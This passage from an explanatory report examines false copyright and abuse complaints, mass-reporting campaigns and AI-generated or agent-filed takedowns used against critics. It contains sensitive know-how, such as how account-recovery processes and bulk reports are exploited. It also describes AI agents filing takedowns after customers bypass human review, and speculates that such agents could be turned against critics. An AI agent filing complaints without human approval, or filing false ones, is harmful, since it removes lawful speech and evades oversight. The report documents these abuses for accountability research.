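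A 16-year-old member of the group explained how this made money. Once Instagram had suspended an account, he wrote to Facebook, falsely claiming to be its owner. Following its process for helping people who had lost an account, Facebook asked for a photograph of him holding a handwritten code. When he sent it, Facebook gave him the account, which he could sell for $20 to $50.

A second group, in Pakistan, sold a browser extension for mass reporting on Facebook at $10 a licence. Kayser-Bril identified about 400 targets in forty countries on the group's lists. Many were members of the Ahmadi religious minority, and others were Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates of gay and transgender rights. The group, rather than its customers, chose the targets. A person's presence on a list doesn't prove that anyone used it to report them. An atheist in Belfast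 who appeared on one said that Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years, but he couldn't tell whether this group was responsible.

People who sell account closures can also use copyright complaints, as the seller in the Monitori case did. In Albania in summer 2026, Instagram accounts covering protests against a luxury development on a protected coast began to disappear. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution* counts dozens of cases, most of which appear to involve copyright complaints, sometimes several within minutes. In Skai.gr's *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram* (2026), users said they had received copyright notices even for material they had made themselves.

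Repro Uncensored, which documents online censorship, reports that one complainant admitted to being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts, but it doesn't say who paid. Opponents accused Prime Minister Edi Rama of having the accounts closed, and he replied that he had lived with their games of blame and shame for as long as he had been in politics (Gazeta Shqip, *Akuzohet se u mbylli llogaritë e Instagram-it mbështetësve të protestës, reagon Rama*, 2026).

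### Does the number of reports matter?

E47's organisers told members that the more people reported a page, the better the chance that it would collapse. Platforms have long denied this. Facebook told The Verge in 2014 that getting lots of people to report something wouldn't get it removed unless it broke a rule.

TikTok gave a similar answer in 2026, after complaints from Ethiopia. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, describes creators who suddenly lost videos or whole accounts and blamed mass reporting by rivals and political opponents. The best known was Adonay Berhane, who told his 5.4 million followers in March that he might be posting his last video. Creators also described a market for reports and suspensions. Sugebo, who writes for the Ethiopian group Inform Africa, says these allegations still need verifying.

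TikTok replied that the article offered only "a few anecdotal opinions" as evidence of such a market. It said it acts on violations of its rules, "not the number of reports we have received", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. The creators had no access to TikTok's records, so they mostly inferred the cause from the timing.

Ethiopians also have reason to complain that TikTok leaves too much hateful content up. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* says that researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported 16 hateful comments that used Amharic, and TikTok removed or limited only five. Users can respond to such neglect with coordinated reporting. When a TikTok user said that the mother of a murdered girl deserved to be raped, other users organised a campaign to report him, according to Global Voices' *The murder of a young girl in Ethiopia* (2024). That campaign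 would look much like an attack on a critic if judged only by the number and timing of the reports.

The best evidence that the volume of reports matters comes from Twitter (now X). At the end of November 2021, it banned people from posting private photographs of others without consent. Far-right activists used the new rule to report accounts that identified extremists, and within days Twitter had wrongly suspended 12 journalists and anti-extremism researchers. Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists abused its private image policy* says the company received a "significant amount" of malicious reports, but gives no number. Twitter blamed the volume for its teams' errors, according to The Hill's *Twitter says it mistakenly suspended accounts after 'coordinated and malicious reports'*. The rule was also new and vague, so fewer reports might have caused some of the same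 mistakes.

A platform could judge every report on its merits and still remove more posts when more reports arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that it reviews each report separately and wrongly upholds 1 in 100 groundless reports. If 100 people report a post that breaks no rules, the chance that at least one report succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, assuming that each reviewer's mistakes are independent of the others'. If the platform instead groups the 100 reports and reviews the post once, the chance is 1%.

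Evidence also suggests that a single report can be enough. Facebook used to suspend people immediately after one report that they weren't using their real name, but it had stopped by the time Global Voices published *Billions served?* (2018). The methods in the Bangladeshi tutorials don't require a large group either. In both cases, the person reporting used a rule that the platform enforced quickly and with little checking.

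Choosing which post to report can be as effective as choosing which rule to cite. A Cambodian official named Duong, whose team reported critics of the country's then leader Hun Sen, told BuzzFeed in 2018 that the team looked for posts that Facebook would also find objectionable. Those reports may well have been valid, and neither a limit on the number of reports nor a penalty for false ones would have stopped the team.

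Some suspensions that people blame on mass reporting may have nothing to do with reports. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Meta's software deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. On 17 October 2026, Instagram shut out the No Kings coalition for several hours during its national day of protest. Meta blamed an error by its automated systems, according to Free Press' *Tell Meta*, a petition that accuses the company of giving in to political pressure. Without that explanation, supporters might reasonably have suspected mass reporting by opponents.

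The known cases are also a skewed sample, because a critic who loses an account after a raid tells journalists about it, while one whose account survives may never learn that there was a raid. The cases are therefore evidence that mass reporting sometimes works, but not of how often. The platforms are probably right that no fixed number of reports brings down an account, but the Twitter case makes it hard to believe that the number has no effect. A large group can also report many posts under several different rules until one of the reports succeeds.

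### Complaints about whole websites

Abuse complaints can make a whole website unreachable. In autumn 2025, AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software and runs a DNS service, received a demand to block Archive.today. A DNS service looks up the numerical address behind a domain name when someone visits a site. The service can block an entire site for its users by refusing to look up the domain, but it can't block individual pages.

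Archive.today stores copies of web pages at users' request. Many people use it to get around paywalls, but it also preserves pages that their owners delete or change. Those saved pages can help people targeted with backdated copies.

AdGuard's *Behind the complaints* says the demand to block Archive.today came from the Web Abuse Association Defense, which described itself as a French group fighting child sexual abuse material. The group alleged that Archive.today had refused to remove such material since 2023, and threatened AdGuard when it hesitated. AdGuard's lawyers found that French law might require the company to block the site, at least for users in France.

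AdGuard blocked archive.today for a time. A Privacy Guides forum discussion, *Adguard DNS is blocking archive.today due to legal requests from the EU*, quotes AdGuard's chief technology officer as saying that the site hosted child pornography and "refuses to remove it when notified". Other large DNS services didn't seem to be blocking the site, so people could still reach it by switching to one of them.

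AdGuard then asked Archive.today for its side. The archive replied within hours that it would remove the material and that nobody had told it about those pages before. AdGuard confirmed that the material was gone and started looking into the complainant. The association had registered only in early 2025. Its official records of the offending pages dated from August 2025, though the dispute supposedly went back to 2023. Archive.today also shared a similar complaint that it said another company had received. That complaint appeared to come from a real lawyer, but the sender had used a newly registered domain containing the lawyer's surname.

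AdGuard concluded that the complaints looked extremely suspicious and said it would go to the French police. It didn't find out who was behind them. The FBI was investigating Archive.today at about the same time and had demanded the owner's details from the site's registrar, but AdGuard couldn't connect the investigation to the complaints.

The complaint about Archive.today was partly true, since the site did host the illegal material. If AdGuard had ignored the demand because the sender looked dubious, the material might have stayed online. But the claim that the archive had refused to remove it seems to have been false, and that alleged refusal was the only reason to block the whole site. AdGuard could have checked the claim with one email before blocking anything.

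Asking a site's owner about a complaint is less useful when the complaint is accurate and the law itself is the problem. In September 2026 the Russian censorship agency Roskomnadzor told the Texas web host WP Engine that the Tyranny Tracker, a site about authoritarian governments, violated Russian law. WP Engine gave the site's owner, the Human Rights Foundation, 24 hours to block visitors from Russia or have the host do it. The foundation refused and asked the company to reconsider. The foundation found that by late afternoon that day, people in Russia could no longer open the site.

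## What does AI change about filing false complaints?

People can file complaints in bulk without a chatbot. The teenagers who attacked Instagram accounts did it with free scripts, and publishers looking for pirated copies don't need a chatbot either. So it helps to separate three things that are often all called "AI".

Matching software finds copies of a work, and a bulk form or script then sends nearly the same complaint about each one. Generative AI can write plausible complaints that are each worded differently, and can fabricate evidence to attach to them. An AI agent can search for targets, work out which companies to complain to, submit the forms and follow up. Businesses already use all three kinds of tool, but there is little evidence that anyone has used generative AI or agents against critics.

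| | Commercial use | Use against critics |
|---|---|---|
| Matching software, scripts and bulk forms | Routine for years | Documented for platform reports, likely for some copyright notices |
| Complaints or evidence made by generative AI | Documented | One unconfirmed account, of AI-made screenshots in the Chinese operation |
| AI agents that find targets and file | Documented up to the point of filing | Expected, but no public case |

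### Matching software and bulk forms

At its best, the older automation is fairly careful. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool* describes a system for large copyright owners that searches public videos, detects new uploads of videos they have already had taken down, and lets them request removal through a form designed for high-volume requests. Each complaint starts from an actual match, although software can't easily distinguish piracy from a critic quoting a clip.

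Other senders are much less careful. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* for the second half of 2024 shows how much work they can create without a chatbot. Automattic, which runs the blog host WordPress.com, received 13,554 trademark notices about gambling spam in those six months, many of them duplicates, and only 129 about everything else. It judged 7,426 trademark notices non-actionable. The remaining 6,000 or so presumably had some basis, so Automattic couldn't just discard them all. Years earlier, TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* attributed many of the company's rejections to inaccurate automated processes.

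### Complaints written by AI

The clearest case of AI-generated notices sent in bulk involves Enforcity, which sells takedown services to creators on the subscription site OnlyFans. According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), its staff processed 838 unusable notices from Enforcity in the second half of 2025, about a third of all the DMCA notices WordPress.com received in that time. The notices concerned material that Automattic didn't host. Some pointed to pages with no content, and others to search addresses containing the complainant's keywords that returned no results. The software seems to have generated plausible addresses that nobody opened, but Enforcity hasn't confirmed that.

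There was nothing for the notices to remove, but they wasted the time of Automattic's staff, who review such notices by hand, and delayed responses to people with valid complaints.

Automattic suspects that the cause is largely "payment structures that reward the submission of reports regardless of their legitimacy". Enforcity's advertised prices only partly fit that theory, because its plans start at $29 a month and a flat fee doesn't pay the firm more for each extra notice. But a high count is good advertising, and Enforcity claims more than 350 million removals on its website.

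Enforcity replied that it was cooperating with Automattic and improving its AI checks, and said "technical or URL-structure factors" might explain the rejections. It also said it was reviewing whether anyone had submitted notices without proper authorisation, the one thing a DMCA complainant clearly swears to. The firm claims that Google removes 95.6% of the addresses it reports. If so, its software may be useful to creators whose work has been pirated, even though it was useless on WordPress.com. Automattic first contacted Enforcity in September 2025, but the firm was still sending hundreds of notices in January 2026 and stopped only after more contact.

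Enforcity's notices were easy to reject once someone looked at them. A more capable sender could use AI to make a weak complaint look strong, and there is good evidence from another field that this works. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied more than 1.1 million complaints about financial firms to a US consumer regulator. They used detection software to identify complaints that AI had probably written. The share of these complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% by March 2024. Firms gave some form of relief to 49.3% of the people who filed them, compared with 39.9% of people who had probably written their own.

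People who use AI may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the researchers also used local differences in internet access and home language to isolate the effect of AI, which they estimated at 6.9 percentage points. In three further experiments, 1,010 participants acting as complaint handlers were more likely to grant relief when the same facts were presented better.

It is unclear how far this applies to takedowns. Much of a DMCA notice is standard wording, and a platform report is often a choice from a menu, so there is little for AI to improve. The effect should be larger where the complainant has to explain what happened, as in an abuse complaint to a web host. AI should also help honest complainants. Shin and colleagues found that early use of AI was concentrated in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home, and that the people who used it would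 otherwise have tended to do worse. AI could help someone reporting a fake bank page in their second language as much as it helps someone lying about a news site.

AI-written text may also leave reviewers with fewer clues. If software worded every notice differently, the notices wouldn't share a phrase like the one Tax Policy Associates searched for. Volunteers who review code for open-source projects describe a similar loss in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). They used to be able to tell from a contributor's mistakes what the person had misunderstood, and one said that AI now hides those gaps in understanding.

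AI can also invent a respectable-looking sender. 404 Media's *A ‘Law Firm’ of AI Generated Lawyers Is Sending Fake Threats* describes "Commonwealth Legal", a firm with invented lawyers that sent a copyright threat to the publisher of a small website. The sender wanted the publisher to link to the supposed client's site, which can raise that site's search ranking.

### Two cases where the software's part is unclear

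In October 2026 the writer and musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song, after a claim by a company called Media Nov Records. The song is in the public domain, so anyone may record it, and the recording was Shokin's own. Both of her counter-notices failed. YouTube replied that it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason and told her to contact the claimant, which didn't answer her emails and didn't seem to have a working phone.

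*How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that Media Nov runs 500 channels of low-quality AI content and abuses YouTube's automated copyright systems. The company advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognises its clients' music. But the claim against the musician, Shokin, may have a more innocent explanation. A sample company had sold her recording without her knowledge, and dozens of producers had used it in their own tracks. Matching software with one of those tracks on file could have detected her voice in both recordings and treated the original as the copy. Nothing published so far shows whether a person checked the claim, or whether AI wrote it.

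The shutdown of itch.io, a site where independent developers publish games, did far more damage. In December 2024 its domain name stopped working after a complaint about a single page. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn't their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reports both sides' accounts. BrandShield, a brand-protection company whose clients include the toy company Funko, said that its "AI-driven platform" had detected abuse on the page and that it had asked only for that page to be removed. Funko said the page imitated the website of its game Funko Fusion. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, said it was a fan page with screenshots and links to the official site. He accused BrandShield of alleging "fraud and phishing" to get faster action than it would with an ordinary copyright or trademark complaint.

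Corcoran removed the page anyway and told both the web host and the domain registrar, days before the shutdown. The host closed the case. The registrar, iwantmyname, never replied and later disabled the whole domain. Corcoran assumed that nobody had closed the ticket and that an automatic system disabled the domain when the deadline passed. If he was right, the AI may have misread a fan page, but much simpler software shut down the site. The site was back by the next morning.

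These were commercial cases. Shokin, itch.io and WordPress.com hadn't criticised the companies that complained about them, and there is no sign that Enforcity, Media Nov or BrandShield was trying to silence anyone. But a critic targeted with the same software would have had the same trouble.

### Agents that file

Security and brand-protection firms already sell AI agents that file complaints with little or no human involvement. OpenAI (2025) describes an agent from Outtake that uses OpenAI's models to scan websites, app stores, social platforms and advertisements. A model classifies each finding, for example as phishing, impersonation or a copyright violation. If the case meets the customer's criteria, the agent compiles the evidence, then drafts and files the notice. Customers can step in on difficult cases.

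Doppel, another security firm, runs each suspected threat through several rounds of checks by different models. According to OpenAI's *Doppel’s AI defense system stops attacks before they spread* (2025), the system starts enforcement automatically if its confidence is above a threshold and sends unclear cases to human analysts. Doppel says the system cut its analysts' workload by 80% and tripled the number of threats it can handle. Speed matters because a phishing site can cheat thousands of people and disappear within an hour.

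A third firm, MarqVision, promised human review but soon let customers bypass it. MarqVision's *Introducing AI-Powered Rapid Takedowns for Brand Impersonation* told customers that a human reviewer "confirms every significant decision". Chae's later announcement, *Introducing Smart Rules and Activity Log for Brand Impersonation*, presented that sign-off as the bottleneck. Customers can now choose a severity score above which the software files takedown requests without waiting for human approval.

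MarqVision says its system was 99.8% accurate across 48,253 cases of suspected fake domains and 86.3% accurate across 3,315 suspected scam advertisements, or about 100 errors on domains and 450 on advertisements. The company doesn't explain what counts as an error, so some of these could be fakes it missed rather than honest pages it flagged. The gap between the two rates suggests that customers who trust the software on domains shouldn't assume it is as accurate on everything else.

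All these accounts are marketing, and the performance figures come from the sellers, but they are still decent evidence that the products exist and work roughly as described. None of them describes an agent answering a counter-notice or arguing with a reviewer who has refused a request, so automated follow-up is still largely a prediction.

The use of such an agent against critics is also only a prediction so far. The agent would follow much the same steps: search for a name, pick out the unflattering pages, find the companies that could remove them and write to each. MarqVision's software already identifies every registrar, host and platform that could act on a fake site. In the itch.io case, two companies received complaints, and action by one was enough to bring the site down. A commercial product built to recognise phishing might well block an attempt to report a newspaper article as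 a scam, but someone with bad intentions could build an agent without that check.

### When does a false complaint pay?

Filing a false complaint benefits the filer when the success rate multiplied by the value of a removal is greater than the cost of filing plus the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of being punished for one complaint multiplied by the size of the punishment.

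As an illustration, suppose that 1 false complaint in 100 succeeds and that nobody is punished for filing one. If each complaint costs €20, a removal costs €2,000 on average, but if each costs €0.02, a removal costs €2.

These numbers are plausible. By Masson's account, 99.2% of the nearly 34,000 notices in the Lumen study failed, so just under 1 in 100 succeeded. Freelancers on Fiverr charge about €20 for a takedown request. Trademark Engine's *Keep Copyright Content Thieves at Bay* advertises unlimited takedowns for $4.99 a month, which is about two cents each for a customer who files 250 a month.

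| Cost of one complaint | Success rate | Expected penalty per complaint | Average cost of one removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 1 in 100 | €0 | €2,000 |
| €0.02 | 1 in 100 | €0 | €2 |
| €0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | €0 | €20 |
| €0.02 | 1 in 100 | €20 | €2,002 |

The result depends most on the assumption that nobody is punished. The success rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 to cancel out the saving from cheaper complaints. An expected penalty of €20 per complaint, equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay €20,000, would have the same effect. Even an expected penalty of ten cents per complaint raises the cost of a removal from €2 to €12 when complaints cost two cents to file, though it would hardly have mattered when they cost €20.

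The success rate could also change with volume. A platform that notices a flood of complaints from one sender may reject them all. If a platform applies its first decision on an article to every later complaint about it, sending more won't improve the odds. Tired reviewers, on the other hand, may start approving complaints.

Cheap filing may not change much for valuable targets. The seller whom OCCRP contacted in the Monitori case charges thousands of dollars, and three complaints were enough to remove the channel. Unless he had also filed many complaints that failed, his success rate was far better than 1 in 100 and he didn't need AI. Cheap filing would matter more for targets that weren't worth the trouble before, such as a small blog or one unflattering review. Many people who wouldn't pay €2,000 to remove a bad review might pay €2.

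The sender doesn't pay for the review, either. If each of Enforcity's 838 notices took five minutes to review, which is another assumption, Automattic's staff spent about 70 hours on them. At two cents each, the notices would have cost less than €17 to send. At five minutes each, the 13,554 gambling notices of the year before would have taken more than 1,100 hours to review, although duplicates are probably quicker. So the older automation could already waste far more of a company's time than Enforcity did.

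### Do reviewers and targets gain as much?

AI can also help the people who review complaints. Software can open a reported address or compare two texts in seconds, which would have been enough to expose Enforcity's notices and those against Press Gazette. AI could also look for an older copy in a web archive or check whether a supposed lawyer's domain is only a week old. It is harder to judge whether a critic's use of a film clip is fair, and a reviewer who relies on AI for that may reject valid complaints as well as accept bad ones.

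*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, argues that human review becomes nominal once material keeps arriving faster than people can check it. Having AI do the review introduces its own errors, and having people do it uses up the time the platform was trying to save. The paper therefore favours limiting how much comes in. Some open-source projects have already done this. One maintainer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* said the project had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. A platform that did the same with complaints would shut out some people who urgently need something removed.

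Targets can use AI to write their replies. Tax Policy Associates pointed out in 2024 that senders could automate their complaints while targets had to answer each one individually, and a chatbot makes answering much quicker. Targets must still swear to a counter-notice under penalty of perjury and hand over a home address. Better writing also might not have helped Shokin, who couldn't get anyone to look at her case properly.

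Nobody seems to have measured whether complainants, reviewers or targets gain most from AI in takedown disputes. The nearest evidence is about financial complaints, and it is mixed. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) describes how AI is affecting the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Harris is the service's chief operating officer. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be written largely by AI. Some were clearer and helped staff get to the point sooner. Others cited invented laws or past decisions, which caseworkers had to check. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. The service uses AI to help its staff, but people still make the decisions.

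On balance, people who file dishonestly probably gain more from AI than reviewers or targets do, at least for now. A sender can fail 99 times in 100 and still get something removed, while a reviewer who makes a mistake either removes lawful speech or leaves something harmful online. Platforms see all their complaints together, so they can recognise a bad sender and stop reading its notices. That works well against a company like Enforcity, which used its own name, but less well against someone who invents a new name for each complaint, which AI also makes easier.

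## How common are false complaints?

Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the web addresses that people asked it to remove from Bing on copyright grounds in the first half of 2026, according to its *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. WordPress.com rejected 86% of the takedown notices it processed in the second half of 2025, according to AI Productivity's *WordPress.com Rejects 86% of DMCA Notices as AI-Powered Abuse Surges*. Neither figure is the share of complaints that are false. Both companies apply the same US law, and their figures differ so much mainly because they hear from different senders and because Microsoft counts web addresses while WordPress.com counts notices.

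Google Search received complaints about more than 5 billion web addresses in 2025. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google removed about 54% of them from its results. Another 35% weren't in its index, 8% were duplicates of earlier complaints, and Google took no action on 3%.

YouTube comes closest to publishing a rate of false complaints. Its reviewers judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form in 2025 made "a likely false assertion of copyright ownership", according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That was more than ten times the rate in YouTube's other removal tools, which fewer people can use. The article's figures imply that YouTube removed about 2.7 million videos through the form that year, so 6% of requests would cover at least 160,000 videos. YouTube's report on the second half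 of 2023 breaks the results down by tool.

| Service and period | What it counts | Who can file | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, 2025 | Web addresses (over 5 billion) | Anyone | Probably software, for the most part | 54% removed, 35% not in index, 8% duplicates, 3% no action |
| Bing, January to June 2026 | Web addresses (255 million) | Anyone | Microsoft, after a first screening | 99.71% accepted |
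| YouTube public form, 2025 | Videos | Anyone | Review team | Over 6% judged false |
| YouTube Enterprise form, July to December 2023 | Videos | Large copyright owners | Review team | 98.60% removed, 0.00% judged false |
| WordPress.com, July to December 2025 | Notices (2,431) | Anyone | Staff, by hand | 86% rejected |

Bing's acceptance rate is slightly inflated because Microsoft excludes complaints that fail its first screening. Microsoft says the figures cover more than 95% of requests, so the true rate is probably still high.

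### Addresses, notices and videos

A takedown notice can list one page or thousands. GitHub, which hosts software projects, processed 2,661 notices in 2025 and took down 47,228 projects in response, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Nearly half of those projects came down in two months, probably because a few complaints targeted projects that many people had copied.

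A company that counts notices gives a list of 10,000 pirated films the same weight as a complaint about one news story, while a company that counts addresses gives the list 10,000 times the weight. Counting notices can also hide errors within a notice. Automattic's *Intellectual Property* counts a trademark notice as successful if the company removed "some or all" of the content, even if the sender was right about only one page in ten.

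Ibosiola, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, collected a year of complaints from Lumen's archive, most of them sent to Google. In 2017 the archive received 1.9 million notices from 38,523 senders, covering 1.05 billion web addresses. The ten senders who reported the most addresses accounted for about 10% of the notices but 76% of the addresses. The smallest 90% of senders reported only 550,000 addresses. Even if all of those reports were false, they would make up only about 0.05% of all reported addresses.

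Ibosiola and colleagues didn't check whether the complaints were accurate, but they found that 22% of the sites' domain names soon stopped working. This is weak evidence that the complaints were valid, since pirate sites often change address anyway.

### One large sender can hide many false complaints

Link-Busters, which looks for pirated copies on behalf of book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion addresses to Google in 2025, well over half the total. The next largest senders were Rivendell, with about 420 million, and MG Premium, which works for the owner of Pornhub, with 390 million. TorrentFreak says Link-Busters has a good record on accuracy because it targets only shadow libraries (sites that give away pirated books and papers).

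A large, accurate sender can keep the overall rate of false complaints low even when other senders are often wrong. If one firm files 9,900 correct complaints and 100 other people file one each, half of them false, only 0.5% of all complaints are false.

| Sender | Complaints | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 9,900 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 other people | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

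If the firm doubles its output the next year and nobody else changes, the overall share of false complaints falls to about 0.25%, even though the same number of people have lost a page, or had to fight to keep one, because someone lied.

A similar difference lies behind Google's 3%, which comes to about 150 million addresses. If none of them came from Link-Busters, Google took no action on about 8% of what everyone else reported. An anonymous search specialist told Waugh that the online gambling business sees thousands of false notices a day, though nobody has verified this. Even 5,000 a day, each about one page, would add up to 1.8 million pages a year, less than 0.04% of the addresses Google received. Abuse on that scale could ruin the sites involved without noticeably changing Google's percentages.

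A bad sender can also distort an average. Without Enforcity's unusable notices, WordPress.com's rejection rate for the second half of 2025 would still have been about 79%, rather than 86%. TorrentFreak had reported a rate of 83% years earlier, so most of the problem is older than Enforcity.

### Rejected complaints and false complaints

Companies reject complaints for many reasons besides dishonesty. In the first half of 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts websites, acted on 31% of the phishing reports and 44% of the copyright reports it received. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* explains that many of the others were incomplete, invalid, or about material the company had already dealt with. If ten people report the same fake bank page, all ten are right, but Cloudflare may act on only the first report.

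A single company's rate can also change quickly. Cloudflare had acted on only 12% of copyright reports in the previous six months. It received about 11,500 copyright reports in that period and nearly 125,000 in the next, so the change probably had more to do with who was complaining than with how honest people were.

Requests in Google's "not in index" category are hard to classify as valid or false. They list addresses that takedown software found or predicted before Google had indexed them. If the software predicts correctly, the request keeps a pirate site's next address out of search. A wrong prediction may list a page that never exists, and that complaint is harmless but not valid.

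YouTube's breakdown is more useful because it separates suspected lies from mistakes. Of the videos reported through its public form in the second half of 2023, reviewers rejected requests against 6.17% as abuse and 6.48% as invalid. An invalid request might come from a fan with no authority to act for a musician, or from someone using the copyright form to complain about privacy. So nearly half of the rejections were for suspected dishonesty.

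YouTube turned down another 0.42% because of exceptions to copyright such as fair use. It gives the example of a company that tries to remove a video criticising its business practices because the video includes parts of the company's advertisement. The company may well be trying to silence a critic, but it owns the advertisement, so YouTube doesn't count the request as abuse.

The abuse rate on the form was 8.6% in YouTube's first report, in 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. The rate has since fallen to just over 6%, but the reason is unclear. People may be filing fewer false complaints or more honest ones, or those who file false complaints may have got better at avoiding detection.

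These statistics all leave out the false complaints that succeed. If a backdated copy fools the reviewer, the company records a removal. The Wall Street Journal found hundreds of stories that Google had removed after complaints from people who often used apparently fake identities. Many of the complaints seemed bogus, according to the Center for Media and Social Impact's *How much copyright censorship is OK?*, and the stories alleged wrongdoing by convicted criminals, foreign officials and businesspeople. In Google's figures, those complaints would have looked the same as accurate reports of pirated films. For the same reason, a company with careful reviewers will report more false complaints than a careless one that receives the same notices.

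### Studies of accuracy

Someone independent has to compare notices with the pages they target to find out how many are wrong. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) did this with two sets of notices, one of automated notices to Google's web search and one mostly from smaller senders. Its best-known finding is that nearly 30% of takedown requests were "questionable".

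Urban and colleagues found that software and people made different kinds of mistakes. Errors in automated notices were mostly in identifying the work in question, while smaller senders more often had a weak claim, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. Individuals also left out required parts of the notice or used it to complain about defamation, according to Mondaq's *A Report on Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. YouTube's recent figures fit this pattern, since its public form has far more rejections than its tool for large copyright owners.

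A critique on a University of Akron blog called the study narrow and misleading, and said its proposed reforms "invariably disfavor copyright owners". The critique has a point about the 30% figure, because a notice with a missing statement is questionable even if the film it targets is pirated. The figure measures how often there was reason to doubt a notice. The share of notices that targeted lawful material could be much lower, and the figure does not show how many senders lied.

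The study is also ten years old. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, lists five studies of notice accuracy, the latest from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tewari's 2022 count of backdated notices is newer, but she looked for only one kind of abuse, so her count can't be used to estimate what share of all notices are false.

### The case that most notices are accurate

Rightsholders say that most notices are accurate, and they are very probably right if each reported web address is counted separately. Bing's 99.71% and the 98.60% on YouTube's Enterprise form partly reflect the companies' willingness to remove things. But lenient reviewing can't be the whole explanation, because a sender who reports pages on a site that exists to give away pirated books will rarely be wrong.

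Rightsholders also face a burden that rejection rates don't measure. Dominic Young, a media executive, told Waugh that owners have to police the entire internet for copies of their work, and that they can usually get a copy removed at most, without any payment. Until it is removed, both the uploader and the platform can make money from it. Young also thinks that the lack of consequences for false notices makes censorship easy.

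The accuracy of the average notice shouldn't reassure journalists much, though, because Link-Busters doesn't report news articles. For journalists, the relevant figure is the share of notices against news articles that are false, which could be very high even if the overall share is well under 1%.

### Have false notices hit a third of journalists?

Waugh cites research as showing that one in three journalists working in exile or in the global south has faced bogus DMCA notices. The figure comes from Radsch's *Weaponizing Privacy and Copyright Law for Censorship* (2023), which makes the narrower claim that a third of "surveyed independent news organizations" in those places reported receiving DMCA takedown notices.

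The survey covered organisations rather than journalists, and it counted all notices, whether or not they were bogus. A news site that uses an agency's photograph without paying, for example, can receive a valid notice. Radsch gives no sample size beside the figure and cites her own book chapter, which was then unpublished. The survey may also have missed some notices, because journalists told her in interviews that they sometimes overlook them or lose them in a spam folder. The figure is some evidence that copyright notices are a common problem for these outlets, but it doesn't show how many of the notices were false.

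Another figure in the same article is out of date. Waugh writes that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million requests a day, a figure Radsch took from a 2020 Wall Street Journal article. By 2025 Google was receiving reports about 14 million web addresses a day.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody has measured what share of complaints target critics. YouTube says some abusers are political actors trying to censor speech or companies stifling criticism, while others are competitors or bullies, but it publishes no breakdown. Researchers could start with Lumen's archive by sampling senders instead of web addresses, so that Link-Busters counted only once, and then reading the targeted pages. They couldn't do the same for Facebook or Instagram, because Meta doesn't publish its requests in this way. In Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026), a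 researcher at the Canadian group, which studies digital threats to civil society, calls false copyright reports "virtually invisible" compared with bot comments.

The share of complaints written by AI is also unknown. Enforcity sent a third of the notices WordPress.com received, but it is one firm, and the service receives only about 13 notices a day. The software researchers used to detect AI writing in complaints about banks would work poorly on takedown notices, because so much of their text is standard wording.

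There is even less data on platform reports. Automattic, which also owns Tumblr, received 105 reports of illegal content there under the EU's Digital Services Act in the first half of 2025. It found some kind of violation in 76% of cases, up from 56% in the previous six months. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and people filed these reports through a legal form rather than by picking a reason from a menu. To measure mass reporting, a platform would also have to work out which reports came from the same group. This would be difficult with a group like E47 in Vietnam, whose members often used their real names and accounts and so would look much like unconnected users.

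## Why does lawful material come down, and why do few people contest it?

A web host that receives a takedown notice can err by leaving up something that infringes copyright or by removing something lawful. In the US, the first mistake can be far more expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Goldstein (2026) says in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* that tens of thousands of such awards could together be devastating even for a rich company.

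Removing lawful material usually costs the host very little. Section 512 shields a service from claims over material it removed in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as long as the service follows the counter-notice procedure. An angry customer may leave, but most customers each bring in little money. If a host earns $60 a year from a blog, and ignoring a notice carries more than a 1 in 500 chance of a $30,000 award, the host saves money by removing the post even if the customer leaves.

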